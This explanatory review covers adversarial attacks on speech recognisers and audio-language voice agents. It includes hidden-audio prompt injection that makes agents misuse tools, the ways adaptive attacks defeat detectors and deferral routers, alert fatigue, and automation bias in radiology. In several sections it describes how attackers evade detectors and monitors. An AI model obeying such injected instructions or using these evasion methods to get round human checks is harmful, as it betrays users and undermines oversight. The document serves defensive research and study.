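In one study, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings over headphones in a soundproof room, with as many replays as they liked. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions. Nobody recovered a hidden sentence. The only words that matched it were short, common ones such as "is" and "the", which also occurred in the original. In a separate test, listeners could compare the versions directly, which a victim could not do. They usually rated the original's sound quality higher, so the changes were sometimes audible.

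*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes three listening experiments with 80 online participants. When people heard one recording at a time, 23% reported noise in the altered ones and 19% in the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they heard both versions, they chose the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the last experiment, they judged the two versions identical in 76% of comparisons, and two copies of the same clean recording identical in 85%.

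Both teams fed their audio straight into the recogniser. When Qin and colleagues simulated the echoes of a room, none of these near-inaudible commands worked. A version built to withstand echoes succeeded about half the time, but 83% of listeners heard noise in it, compared with 6% for clean audio. Even that version did not fully work when played through a real loudspeaker.

At that time, an attacker had to choose between a command that people could not hear and one that would still work when played across a room. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, accounted for both human hearing and room echoes while generating the attack, and ran a real over-the-air test. Their listeners found the results less noticeable than those of earlier methods, but the recogniser made more errors transcribing the hidden words.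 The choice matters less when the attacker targets a recording that the user uploads, because the sound never has to cross a room.

### Voice agents that act on what they hear

Older voice assistants turned speech into text and acted on it. Many newer systems use audio-language models, which process sound directly and can reply, search the web or send an email. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) hid instructions in ordinary-sounding clips, such as questions about the weather, and made five such models produce harmful content in 60% to 78% of attempts on average.

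The user might be the attacker in that case, but *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user is the victim. In this indirect prompt injection, the user gives an assistant a meeting recording or music clip that an attacker has altered, and the assistant follows an instruction hidden in the audio instead of the user's request. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, although the attacker did not know what the user would ask. The same method made three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral misuse their tools in 41% to 65% of attempts. The researchers sent these agents audio files over the internet, so the results do not show that the attack would work through a loudspeaker and a microphone.

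To hide the changes, Chen and colleagues shaped them to resemble the natural echo of a room. They used signal measurements to assess how well this worked, and found that the audio had, on average, more than 700 times the power of the added disturbance. But they compared each altered recording with a copy of the original to which they had already added an echo, so the measurements don't show how noticeable the echo itself is, which only a listening test could determine.

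In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined attacks in which someone plays a command while the user is talking. They mixed hidden instructions with users' requests and gave the combined audio to 11 models in a simulated environment with tools. On average, the models followed the hidden instruction in 49% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 69%. Success varied widely by disguise, with DolphinAttack-style commands working in 82% of trials, foreign-language commands in 72% and whispered commands in 6%. A user who hears every word of a foreign-language command may still not know that it is an instruction.

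Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 27%, but it also carried out only 42% of users' requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite may have resisted the attack mainly because it was bad at following any instructions.

Some of these attacks still work when played through loudspeakers. Liu and colleagues found that inaudible commands weakened noticeably with distance, while commands that relied on a foreign language, a dialect or a change of speed remained more effective beyond two metres. They also tested selected attacks on a commercial smartphone in a double-blind study with volunteers, which suggests that people have trouble noticing or understanding some of the injected instructions during normal use. They caution that the results of their physical tests apply only to the devices and places they tested.

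Another possible clue for a user under this kind of attack is that their own request often fails. The 11 models completed 76% of requests without an attack and 25% with one. But a failed request is weak evidence of an attack, since about a quarter fail without one and most people would just repeat themselves. Sometimes the attack succeeded and the user had no failure to notice. Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 69% of trials and fulfilled the user's request in 41%, which add up to 110%, so it must have done both in at least 10% of trials.

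### Which feedback still helps

When the command itself is inaudible or sounds like noise, the user depends on what the device reveals about it.

| Feedback | What the user learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Light, beep or vibration | The device has accepted a command | Does not identify the command |
| Spoken reply after the action | Usually, what the device has done | May come too late to prevent harm |
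| Transcript | Which words the system recognised | Helps only if the user reads it in time |
| Read-back that waits for approval | What the device is about to do | An attacker may be able to fake the approval |

A light or beep that shows a device has accepted a command is most useful when nobody has spoken, because the signal is then suspicious. It is nearly useless against the attack that Liu and colleagues studied, because a user who is talking to the device expects the signal. Carlini and colleagues calculated that it would be almost impossible for an attacker to cancel out a beep with an opposing sound. They were more worried that people would get used to the beep and stop noticing it, as they do with other security warnings.

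A spoken reply such as "calling Anna" is more informative because it names the action. But an attacker who can give a device several commands in a row can lower the volume first. An attacker may also control an audio-language model's reply. In Chen and colleagues' tests without tools, the models' answers contained the attacker's chosen wording in 89% to 95% of trials on average. The reply from a model that has just followed a hidden instruction is therefore poor evidence of what the model did.

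Unlike sound, a transcript lasts, and it shows inaudible commands as plainly as spoken ones. If the user asked for the weather and the screen shows "turn on airplane mode", the mismatch is obvious. The older kind of assistant also acted on the transcript itself. A model that processes sound directly doesn't need a transcript, and one produced by a separate program could differ from the model's interpretation of the sound. Transcripts also do little for people who cannot easily read them. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), which presents a new attack on speech recognisers, warns that people who rely on audio more than text may have little ability to check a recogniser's output or detect interference.

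If a system reads a command back and waits for approval, the user can reject a command they didn't give. Liu and colleagues suggest asking "Did you ask me to...?" when a detector suspects a second voice, but they acknowledge that frequent questions would be a burden. One of the models in Chen and colleagues' tests, Voxtral-Mini, often asked for confirmation without any special safeguard. An attack designed to make it read the user's calendar and e-mail the entries succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 83% and 95% for two other models. The researchers attribute the lower figure to these questions, but the model did not always ask, so its questions are not a reliable safeguard.

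The user's spoken confirmation also needs protection because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker who can hide a command can also hide the word "yes". They considered making the user solve an audio CAPTCHA, a spoken puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. But in 2016, Google's speech recogniser solved more than half of the puzzles from one provider and more than two-thirds from another without a mistake.

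A tap on a phone or a press of a button avoids this problem because sound cannot imitate it. It gives the user an independent channel, one the adversarial input does not affect. The question should be independent too. If ordinary software writes it from the action the device is about to perform, such as "send calendar to this address", a hijacked model cannot describe the action as harmless.

### An unlocked door and an owner in the next room

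Suppose a voice assistant can unlock the front door while its owner is in the next room. An attacker using ultrasound would have to get a transmitter within a couple of metres of the device, for instance by leaving it in the house on an earlier visit. A garbled or masked command could instead come from a video playing on the television, a route Carlini and colleagues suggest for commands in general. The owner might hear that sound through the wall but would have little reason to connect it with the lock.

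Recognising the owner's voice may not prevent the attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, Siri in 2017 accepted its wake phrase only from a voice it had been trained on, but systems of this kind typically accepted the next command from anyone. Carlini and colleagues add that software can imitate a voice from recordings.

The owner cannot see the assistant's light from the next room. They may hear a beep, but in a shared home they could reasonably assume that someone else had spoken to the device. If the assistant said "front door unlocked", they would know what had happened, unless the attacker had turned the volume down. A message on the owner's phone is more dependable because it reaches them in any room and does not rely on the assistant's loudspeaker.

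Even so, the message may come too late. Suppose the lock opens two seconds after the command and an accomplice at the door needs another five seconds to get inside. If the owner notices the message, reads it and locks the door again 15 seconds after the command, the accomplice has already been in the house for eight seconds. Locking the door does not undo the entry, even though the message was clear, the owner judged it correctly and the lock worked.

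If the lock instead stays shut until the owner approves the request on their phone, an owner who is asleep, distracted or slow to answer blocks the attack by doing nothing. This is less convenient, especially for someone who uses voice control because their hands are full or they cannot easily use a touchscreen. Carlini and colleagues considered extra confirmation worthwhile for commands that are damaging or difficult to undo, and unlocking a door is both. Approval would still fail if the owner assumed that a partner or child had made the request, so it protects a person who lives alone better than someone who shares a home.

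## Automatic detectors that call in a human

An owner can approve every request to unlock a front door because there are only a few a day. A hospital that screens thousands of scans, or a website that checks millions of pictures, cannot have a person check each one. Its staff do other work until a program alerts them, so the program has to pick out the cases that need a human.

Systems can call in a human automatically in three main ways. A confidence threshold refers a case when the system's confidence is low. A separate detector checks the input for signs of an attack. A learned deferral rule estimates whether the model or a human expert would handle the case better and assigns it accordingly. Each is meant to warn of failures that would otherwise be silent, but if it misses an attack, nobody reviews the case.

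### Confidence thresholds

A classifier that may decline to answer has a reject option. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, trace the idea to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Chow's rule compares the cost of answering with the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and handing the case to a person costs c. If the classifier's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer costs 1 − p on average. The classifier should therefore

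answer if p ≥ 1 − c, and refer the case if p < 1 − c

If an error costs 50 times as much as a human review, the classifier should refer every case in which its confidence is below 98%. No other rule has a lower average cost, as long as the classifier's confidence equals its true probability of being right.

Under attack, p no longer has that meaning, because the attacker can raise it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses an attack that lets the attacker set how far the score of the chosen class must lead all the others. With ten classes, a lead of 5 gives a confidence of at least 94%, and a lead of 10 gives at least 99.9%.

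An attacker may be able to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong class with very little extra change to the input. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, changing each input value by 1/255 gave the wrong class a probability of about 95%, so a 98% threshold would have referred the case to a person. Changing each value by 2/255, which is still tiny, raises the probability to 99.98%, and the case passes without review.

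A confidence threshold is still useful for ordinary difficulties such as fog or a blurred scan, and it catches attackers who stop as soon as the label changes. But an attacker can also lower the system's confidence on harmless inputs to give reviewers more work.

### Detectors and the attackers who know about them

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, mostly on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, then one designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. All ten failed against the second kind, although two made attacks noticeably harder on simple images. In the three examples that follow, distortion means the overall size of the change to the image.

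| Detector | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack that targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra class for adversarial images | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always succeeded, with 10% more distortion |
| Second network that monitors the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on photographs, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded, with 34% more distortion, still invisible |
| Test of how typical an image is of its class | Worked on digits, failed on photographs | Succeeded on digits, with 86% more distortion, starting to be visible |

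The attacker did not need a copy of the detector. Carlini and Wagner trained their own version of the extra-class classifier on separate data and created images that fooled it, and 98% of those images also fooled the original.

One of the ten detectors had apparently found a general statistical difference between natural and adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the borders of the digit images, where pixels are almost always exactly zero until an attack changes them. An attacker could avoid creating this difference by leaving the borders alone, and it did not appear in colour photographs.

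Later detectors had similar trouble. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences, several of them detectors, and got past them all. They found that the original tests had often reused an attack built for another defence. One technique that worked against many detectors was to alter an image until its representation inside the network matched that of a natural image from another class. This leaves little for a detector to pick up if it relies on unusual activity inside the network.

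The same caution applies to high detection rates in medicine. Joel and colleagues trained detectors to recognize their own attacks on cancer scans. The best detector told altered images from clean ones with 100% accuracy for CT scans and mammograms and 90% for brain MRI, though it was less accurate when the changes were very small. The attacks in these tests were designed to fool only the diagnostic model. The results therefore show that a hospital could catch an attacker who uses standard tools and does not know about the detector, but they provide little evidence that it could catch an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it.

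### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying attacked images correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that the two tasks are closer in difficulty than they seem.

Tramèr showed that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can use it to build a classifier robust at distance ε/2. In his proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of x. A robust classifier cannot reject inputs, so it must label every altered version correctly.

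Suppose x is a picture of a cat and an attacker has turned it into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. The new classifier runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the label must be "cat", because x̂ is within ε of x and the detector is robust there. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label.

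The search always succeeds, because the original picture x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds some other input x′ first, the label will still be right. Both x and x′ are at most ε/2 from x̂, so they are at most ε from each other, and any label the detector gives within ε of x is "cat".

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

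The search makes this construction unusable in practice. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can change by up to four levels in either direction, there are about 10 to the power of 2,931 candidates, and no known method reliably finds an acceptable one quickly for a deep network.

Tramèr argues that the result matters anyway. Researchers do not know how to use extra computing time to gain robustness, and the evidence suggests that the main limit is a shortage of training data. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did. A claim to detect attacks of size 8/255 therefore deserves as much doubt as a claim to classify correctly under attacks of size 4/255.

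Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy under attacks where the best known classifier reached 30%. He thinks overly weak test attacks are a more likely explanation than an unreported breakthrough, since most of the 14 teams had not tried adaptive attacks and other researchers had already broken several of the detectors.

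The proof does not rule out robust detection. Human vision suggests that robust classifiers can exist, and if so, robust detectors can too. Detection also has an advantage over classification because it covers changes twice as large. Among defences with mathematically guaranteed results, one classifier reached 39% accuracy on small photographs for changes up to 4/255, and one detector reached 37% for changes up to 8/255.

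The proof also relies on a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, lacks this property because two small patches in opposite corners do not make one larger patch. The proof therefore does not apply to patches measured this way, and detecting them could be much easier than classifying correctly despite them, or just as hard.

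The barrier applies mainly to detectors that have only the input under attack to work with. If a car can check a speed limit sign against a map that the attacker cannot alter, a robust detector is plausible, because a robust classifier could use the same map.

### Detectors for speech

Speech seemed to offer defenders an advantage over pictures, since each part of a sentence depends on what came before. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) used this dependence to build a simple detector. It transcribes the first half of a recording alone and compares that with the start of the full recording's transcript. For normal speech the two nearly match. In one example, the full transcript began "then good bye said the rats" and the first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps".

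An attacker, by contrast, has tuned the disturbance to produce a particular sentence from the whole recording. When Yang and colleagues cut such a recording in half, a command to cancel a medical appointment came out as "he goes cancer". Their detector achieved an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 on two collections of speech. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked recording looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

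They also tried to defeat their own detector. Attacking only the first half of the recording worked 2% of the time, and attacking the halves separately before joining them failed. An attack that accounted for both the whole recording and the exact cut point lowered the detector's score to 0.61. Cutting at a random point brought the score back up to 0.89, and they concluded that the method could withstand adaptive attacks.

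Tramèr and colleagues later overturned that conclusion when they got past the detector, one of thirteen defences they defeated. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on another audio defence, reports that their attack fooled the detector every time with very little added disturbance. The attack worked by allowing for several possible cutting points at once. Yang and colleagues had tried a weaker version of this idea.

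*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent detector, which runs the same speech recogniser with three number formats that round its calculations slightly differently. The choice of format hardly affects transcripts of normal speech. One version of OpenAI's Whisper, for example, got about 2% of words wrong in clear recordings with all three formats. An attack tuned to one format tends to fail in another, so a large difference between the transcripts is a sign of tampering.

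An attacker who knows about this can tune the disturbance to all three formats together. Pizarro and colleagues therefore combine their method with an older detector that measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each word or part of a word. They report that an attacker then has to add so much noise that people can easily hear it. If this holds up, a human overseer who is listening could notice the attack even when the detector fails to raise an alarm. Others still need to test this claim, which, like the one for temporal dependency, rests on the researchers' own adaptive attack.

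Chen and colleagues, whose hidden instructions hijacked audio-language models, tested a detector that inspects how such a model distributes its attention over the input. When the attacker knew about the detector, 90% of the recordings it flagged were real attacks, but it caught only 69% of the attacks. This is still better than the complete failures of 2017 and 2020. Evading the detector weakened the attack only slightly, lowering the researchers' measure of its success by no more than 0.10. Attackers adapt in the same way to similar programs that look for prompt injection in text.

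### Attacks on the deferral rule

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the human reviewer's accuracy. Suppose a model reads about 80% of a certain kind of blurred scan correctly, and the radiologist on duty reads about 70% correctly. A 90% threshold would send all of these scans to the radiologist and make the results worse. A method called learning to defer avoids this by training a rule to estimate the likely loss from each choice, including any fee for the expert's time.

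In the common two-stage version, the model and the experts are fixed, and engineers train only a router that assigns each case to one of them. The router reads the same input as the model, so an attacker can mislead it too. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of attack. An untargeted attack sends a case to any model or expert other than the best one for it. A targeted attack sends the case to a recipient the attacker has chosen, such as a weak expert or an accomplice who is paid for each case. Attackers can also overload an expert with cases.

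The worst outcome for human override is that the attacker steers the case to the model, so no person looks at it. Montreuil and colleagues' definition of a targeted attack includes this, but their experiments tested only attacks that steer cases to the experts.

They also propose a training method called SARD, which teaches the router to make the same choice for all inputs within a small distance of each other. They compare it with earlier routers on three tasks.

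| Task and measure | Earlier router, no attack | Earlier router, worst attack | SARD, no attack | SARD, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs, accuracy | 72.8% | 13.4% | 67.0% | 49.8% |
| Predicting house prices, error (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects in photographs, precision score | 44.4 | 9.7 | 43.9 | 39.0 |

SARD lowers ordinary accuracy by nearly six percentage points on the first task and by almost nothing on the other two. In place of human experts, the first task used simulated ones with a 94% chance of being right about their assigned categories, and the other two used trained programs.

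SARD also comes with a guarantee about how far the router can fall short of the best possible one under attack. In the simplest case, it has the form

extra cost ≤ ε₀ + 0.69 × ε₁

Here ε₀ is how far the model falls short of the best model of its kind, and ε₁ is how far the router's training falls short of its own optimum. If ε₀ is 0.02 and ε₁ is 0.05, the extra loss is at most about 0.055. Better training therefore brings the router closer to the best possible router, which may still perform badly if the task is hard.

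The guarantee covers only changes up to a fixed size. It also assumes that the attack misleads the router but doesn't change the answers of the model or the experts. That assumption holds for a radiologist who is not fooled by faint noise, but it fails if an attacker uses the same noise to make the model misread the scan and to make the router send the scan to the model.

### A guarantee against any kind of input

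Goldwasser and colleagues drop the limit on the size of the change. Their attacker may submit any inputs at all, and may know the classifier, the training data and the algorithm. They consider a selective classifier, which labels some inputs and rejects the others, and guarantee with high probability that

share of ordinary inputs rejected + share of test inputs mislabelled ≤ ε

After training a classifier, the algorithm searches for a second one that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, because the training data can't be used to tell which classifier is right. It then repeats the search until it finds no other classifier that disagrees with the first on many of the remaining inputs. This also works against an attacker who finds one mistake and submits it thousands of times. A selective classifier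 whose rules are fixed before the new inputs arrive would get every copy wrong, but this algorithm can reject the copies because there are enough of them for the search to find a second classifier that disagrees on them.

The guarantee requires that the correct labels follow the same rule in training and in use, and that this rule belong to a known family of limited flexibility, measured by a number d called the VC dimension. The algorithm also needs a large batch of new inputs before it decides which to reject. Ignoring smaller factors, ε is proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and also of new inputs, so halving ε takes about four times as many of each. Modern neural networks are so flexible that the formula gives them only a weak guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues tested their method only on handwritten letters.

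Because the method needs a batch of inputs, it can't help a driver who has two seconds to react. It suits an overnight check of uploaded pictures, such as the daily review for offensive images that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many of the attacker's inputs are referred to a human. If 30% of new inputs are unlike anything in the training data, and the algorithm rejects 1% of ordinary ones, it may refer up to 31% of the total. Someone has to review those inputs, or the system has to do without an answer for them.

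### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, 100 of them attacks, and a detector catches 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless inputs. That would be a very good result by the standards of the adaptive tests above.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

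Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. The detector correctly passes 99% of harmless inputs, but there are so many of them that false alarms far outnumber real ones. This is called the base-rate problem.

Catching all 100 attacks would barely help, because the detector would still produce 9,999 false alarms and just under 1% of its alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real while catching 90 attacks, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 11,000. Published detectors often have much higher false alarm rates than that. Carlini and Wagner measured 81% detection and 28% false alarms for the network that monitors inner layers. At those rates, only about one alarm in 3,500 would be real.

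The recent audio detector has the same problem, even though 90% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. That figure depends on how common attacks were in the test. If half of the recordings were attacks, the detector must have flagged about 8% of the clean ones. At that false alarm rate, with 100 attacks per million recordings, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

The person who answers the alarms in the first example sees about 112 alarms for every attack. At two minutes each, that is nearly four hours of work per attack. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.1% of the time and would rarely find out about a mistake, because nothing signals a missed attack. The detector catches 90 of every 100 attacks, but if reviewers came to dismiss half of those real alarms, the system would stop only 45.

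An attacker can make this worse by sending harmless inputs that set off the detector. Ten thousand of them could double the queue and hide the real attack in it. Raising the detector's threshold to shorten the queue would let more attacks through.

McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) note in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* that people are bad at spotting tampering, so reviewers rely on explanation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model. An attacker can manipulate these maps as well, so that a fooled model appears to have relied on sensible parts of the picture.

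It is usually easier for the reviewer to label the picture themselves before seeing the model's answer. A false alarm then takes a minute or two of work and does no other harm. Labelling first also keeps the reviewer from starting with the model's answer, which people tend to accept even when their own judgement is better. It does not reduce the number of alarms, and it fails when the attacker has changed what the picture shows, for example by adding a tumour to a scan.

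## Whether people trust their own judgement over the machine's

A person can correctly see what a picture shows and still accept the machine's wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The opposite error is to reject correct output out of unwarranted distrust. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

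Distrusting AI would stop many attacks, but it could also lose the benefits of using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Radiologists who ignored the AI after a few bad experiences would risk losing such gains, so a good overseer has to reject only the wrong outputs.

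### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

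| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers planted these errors themselves, without using adversarial images. But a radiologist whose program misreads a scan because of faint noise is in much the same position, seeing an intact picture with a wrong category beside it. The experiment is therefore a closer test of whether radiologists would reject a fooled program's output than the earlier study in which specialists looked for altered mammograms.

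The size of the effect is less certain. Sánchez points out that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in clinical systems and that the readings had no consequences for patients. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI. Correct suggestions may therefore have caused part of the gap by raising the readers' scores.

A smaller experiment from 2026 includes that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 cases without AI and again, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. This time the errors were the tool's own, though the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that it got wrong. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate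 fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

False alarms had no such effect. In the 14 cases where the tool flagged something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. A false alarm gives readers a spot to inspect and dismiss, which a missed cancer does not. Eye tracking also showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often, and for slightly less time, when the tool had missed a cancer. Automation bias may therefore weaken attention as well as judgement. An attacker who makes a program overlook something may also be harder to catch than one who makes it raise a false alarm.

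False alarms misled some readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Experience helped in both this study and Dratsch's, but even Dratsch's most experienced readers gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

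Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those given language model advice that contained deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given unmodified advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it did not measure how much the course helped. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general habit of taking advice.

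Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). That could help with ordinary errors, but not against an attacker who raises the system's confidence. Dratsch also suggested making users feel accountable for their own decisions, which an attack on the system would not undo.

### Expecting the machine to see what people see

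People may also fail to question a machine because they assume that it reasons as they do. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 160 participants. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that people identify easily but a classifier confidently mislabels. Participants had to predict which of two labels the classifier had chosen, such as "accordion" or "breastplate" for an accordion that it had labelled a breastplate.

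One group received no help. A second saw saliency maps, a kind of explanation map. A third saw four example pictures, two from each class, and a fourth saw both maps and examples. The researchers used a simulated learner to select the examples, keeping a set only if the learner gave the classifier's answer a probability above 80% after seeing it.

The percentages below follow from the coefficients of Folke and colleagues' statistical model and apply to a typical participant and a typical class of object.

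| Help given | Correct predictions when the classifier misread a natural adversarial image | Correct predictions when the classifier was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 88% |

When the classifier was wrong, participants without help predicted its answer much less accurately than the 50% expected from guessing, because they usually expected it to give the answer they would have given themselves. Saliency maps raised their accuracy only to about 50%. The maps evidently weakened the assumption that the classifier was right, but didn't let people predict its errors reliably. Each kind of help also made people slightly worse at predicting the classifier's correct answers, which is a mild form of unwarranted distrust.

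Zhou and Firestone's participants did better in a similar task, but most of them knew to expect surprising answers. An overseer who can see the output does not have to predict it. The assumption that Folke and colleagues measured therefore does the most harm earlier, when the overseer decides whether to check the output.

### Explanations that an attacker can change

Saliency maps helped Folke's participants because they showed the classifier relying on odd parts of the picture. An attacker may be able to remove that clue. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) gives an example in which an invisible perturbation to a photograph of a dog drastically changes the explanation, though the classifier still labels the photograph a dog. *eXIAA* (2025) presents an attack of this kind that does not require access to the model's inner workings.

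These two attacks don't change the classifier's answer, so they don't make the system err on their own. They are a danger to human override when an attacker changes the answer as well. One defence is to average the explanations from several methods. In an example from the survey, an attacker manipulated one method's map, but the average of three other methods changed less. McCoppin and colleagues suggest comparing the map with a computer model of where people look in a picture, since a disagreement could reveal tampering, but they add that attackers can fool those models too.

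Written explanations can be just as misleading. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people answers from an AI system, with explanations written by a language model. Some answers were wrong, and their explanations were meant to make them convincing. Participants reported almost as much trust in these as in correct answers with honest explanations. They were most vulnerable on harder tasks and on questions of fact, in fields such as medicine. Older and more educated participants were more sceptical. The study mainly measured reported trust, rather than whether participants would let an answer stand.

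Explanations can increase automation bias even without an attacker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce this bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to the machine more when its answer is harder to check. A saliency map is therefore most useful to someone it prompts to check the image again.

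### When an attack works in full view

Vadillo and colleagues describe when an attack can succeed even though a person sees the input, the output and sometimes an explanation. Success depends largely on what the person knows and whether they can act on it.

| Situation | Why the attack can still work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person cannot correct the output in time | Noticing the error changes nothing | Mass filtering of online content |
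| The system's decision outranks the expert's | The expert has no power to replace it | Assessing credit risk |
| The person has no expertise | Almost any wrong output looks plausible | Detecting malicious software |
| The person has some expertise | The explanation fits what they can see | Spots on a difficult medical image |
| The person knows only part of the subject | The error lies in the part they don't know | Recognising a reptile but not its species |
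| The person is an expert but the input is ambiguous | More than one answer is defensible | A picture with two objects in it |
| The expert is already mistaken | The system confirms the error | A misread scan |

An attack can also leave the output correct and change only the explanation given for it. A bank's program might rightly refuse a loan but give the wrong reason, so that the applicant corrects the wrong thing before applying again. A correct diagnosis with a false explanation could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A person who checks only whether the answer is right would miss both errors.

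Vadillo and colleagues derived this classification by reasoning and did not test it on people. It is weakest in its treatment of experts. They hold that a highly expert user will by definition notice a wrong output, so an attacker can succeed only by exploiting ambiguity. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists were experts by any ordinary standard, yet their accuracy fell by 37 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong. The classification assumes that people form their own judgement and then compare it with the machine's, but the machine's answer can change their judgement.

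### How visible errors can limit an attack

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, make a similar criticism of research on adversarial examples in general. They searched the titles and abstracts of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 for 15 words such as "human" and "trust", then used software to compare the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics. After checking the results by hand, they concluded that only nine papers, about 0.1%, engaged meaningfully with human factors.

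The true number is probably higher. The count includes no such papers from 2021, when Folke and Vadillo both published their work, so the list, the software or the final check must have excluded some relevant research. But even ten times as many papers would be less than 1% of the total.

Fan and colleagues also propose a model of how trust changes during an attack. A person begins each task with a level of reliance on the machine. If it is at or above a threshold, they accept the machine's answer, and otherwise they use their own. After each task they update their reliance. Leaving aside influences such as self-confidence and time pressure, the rule is

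new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest evaluation

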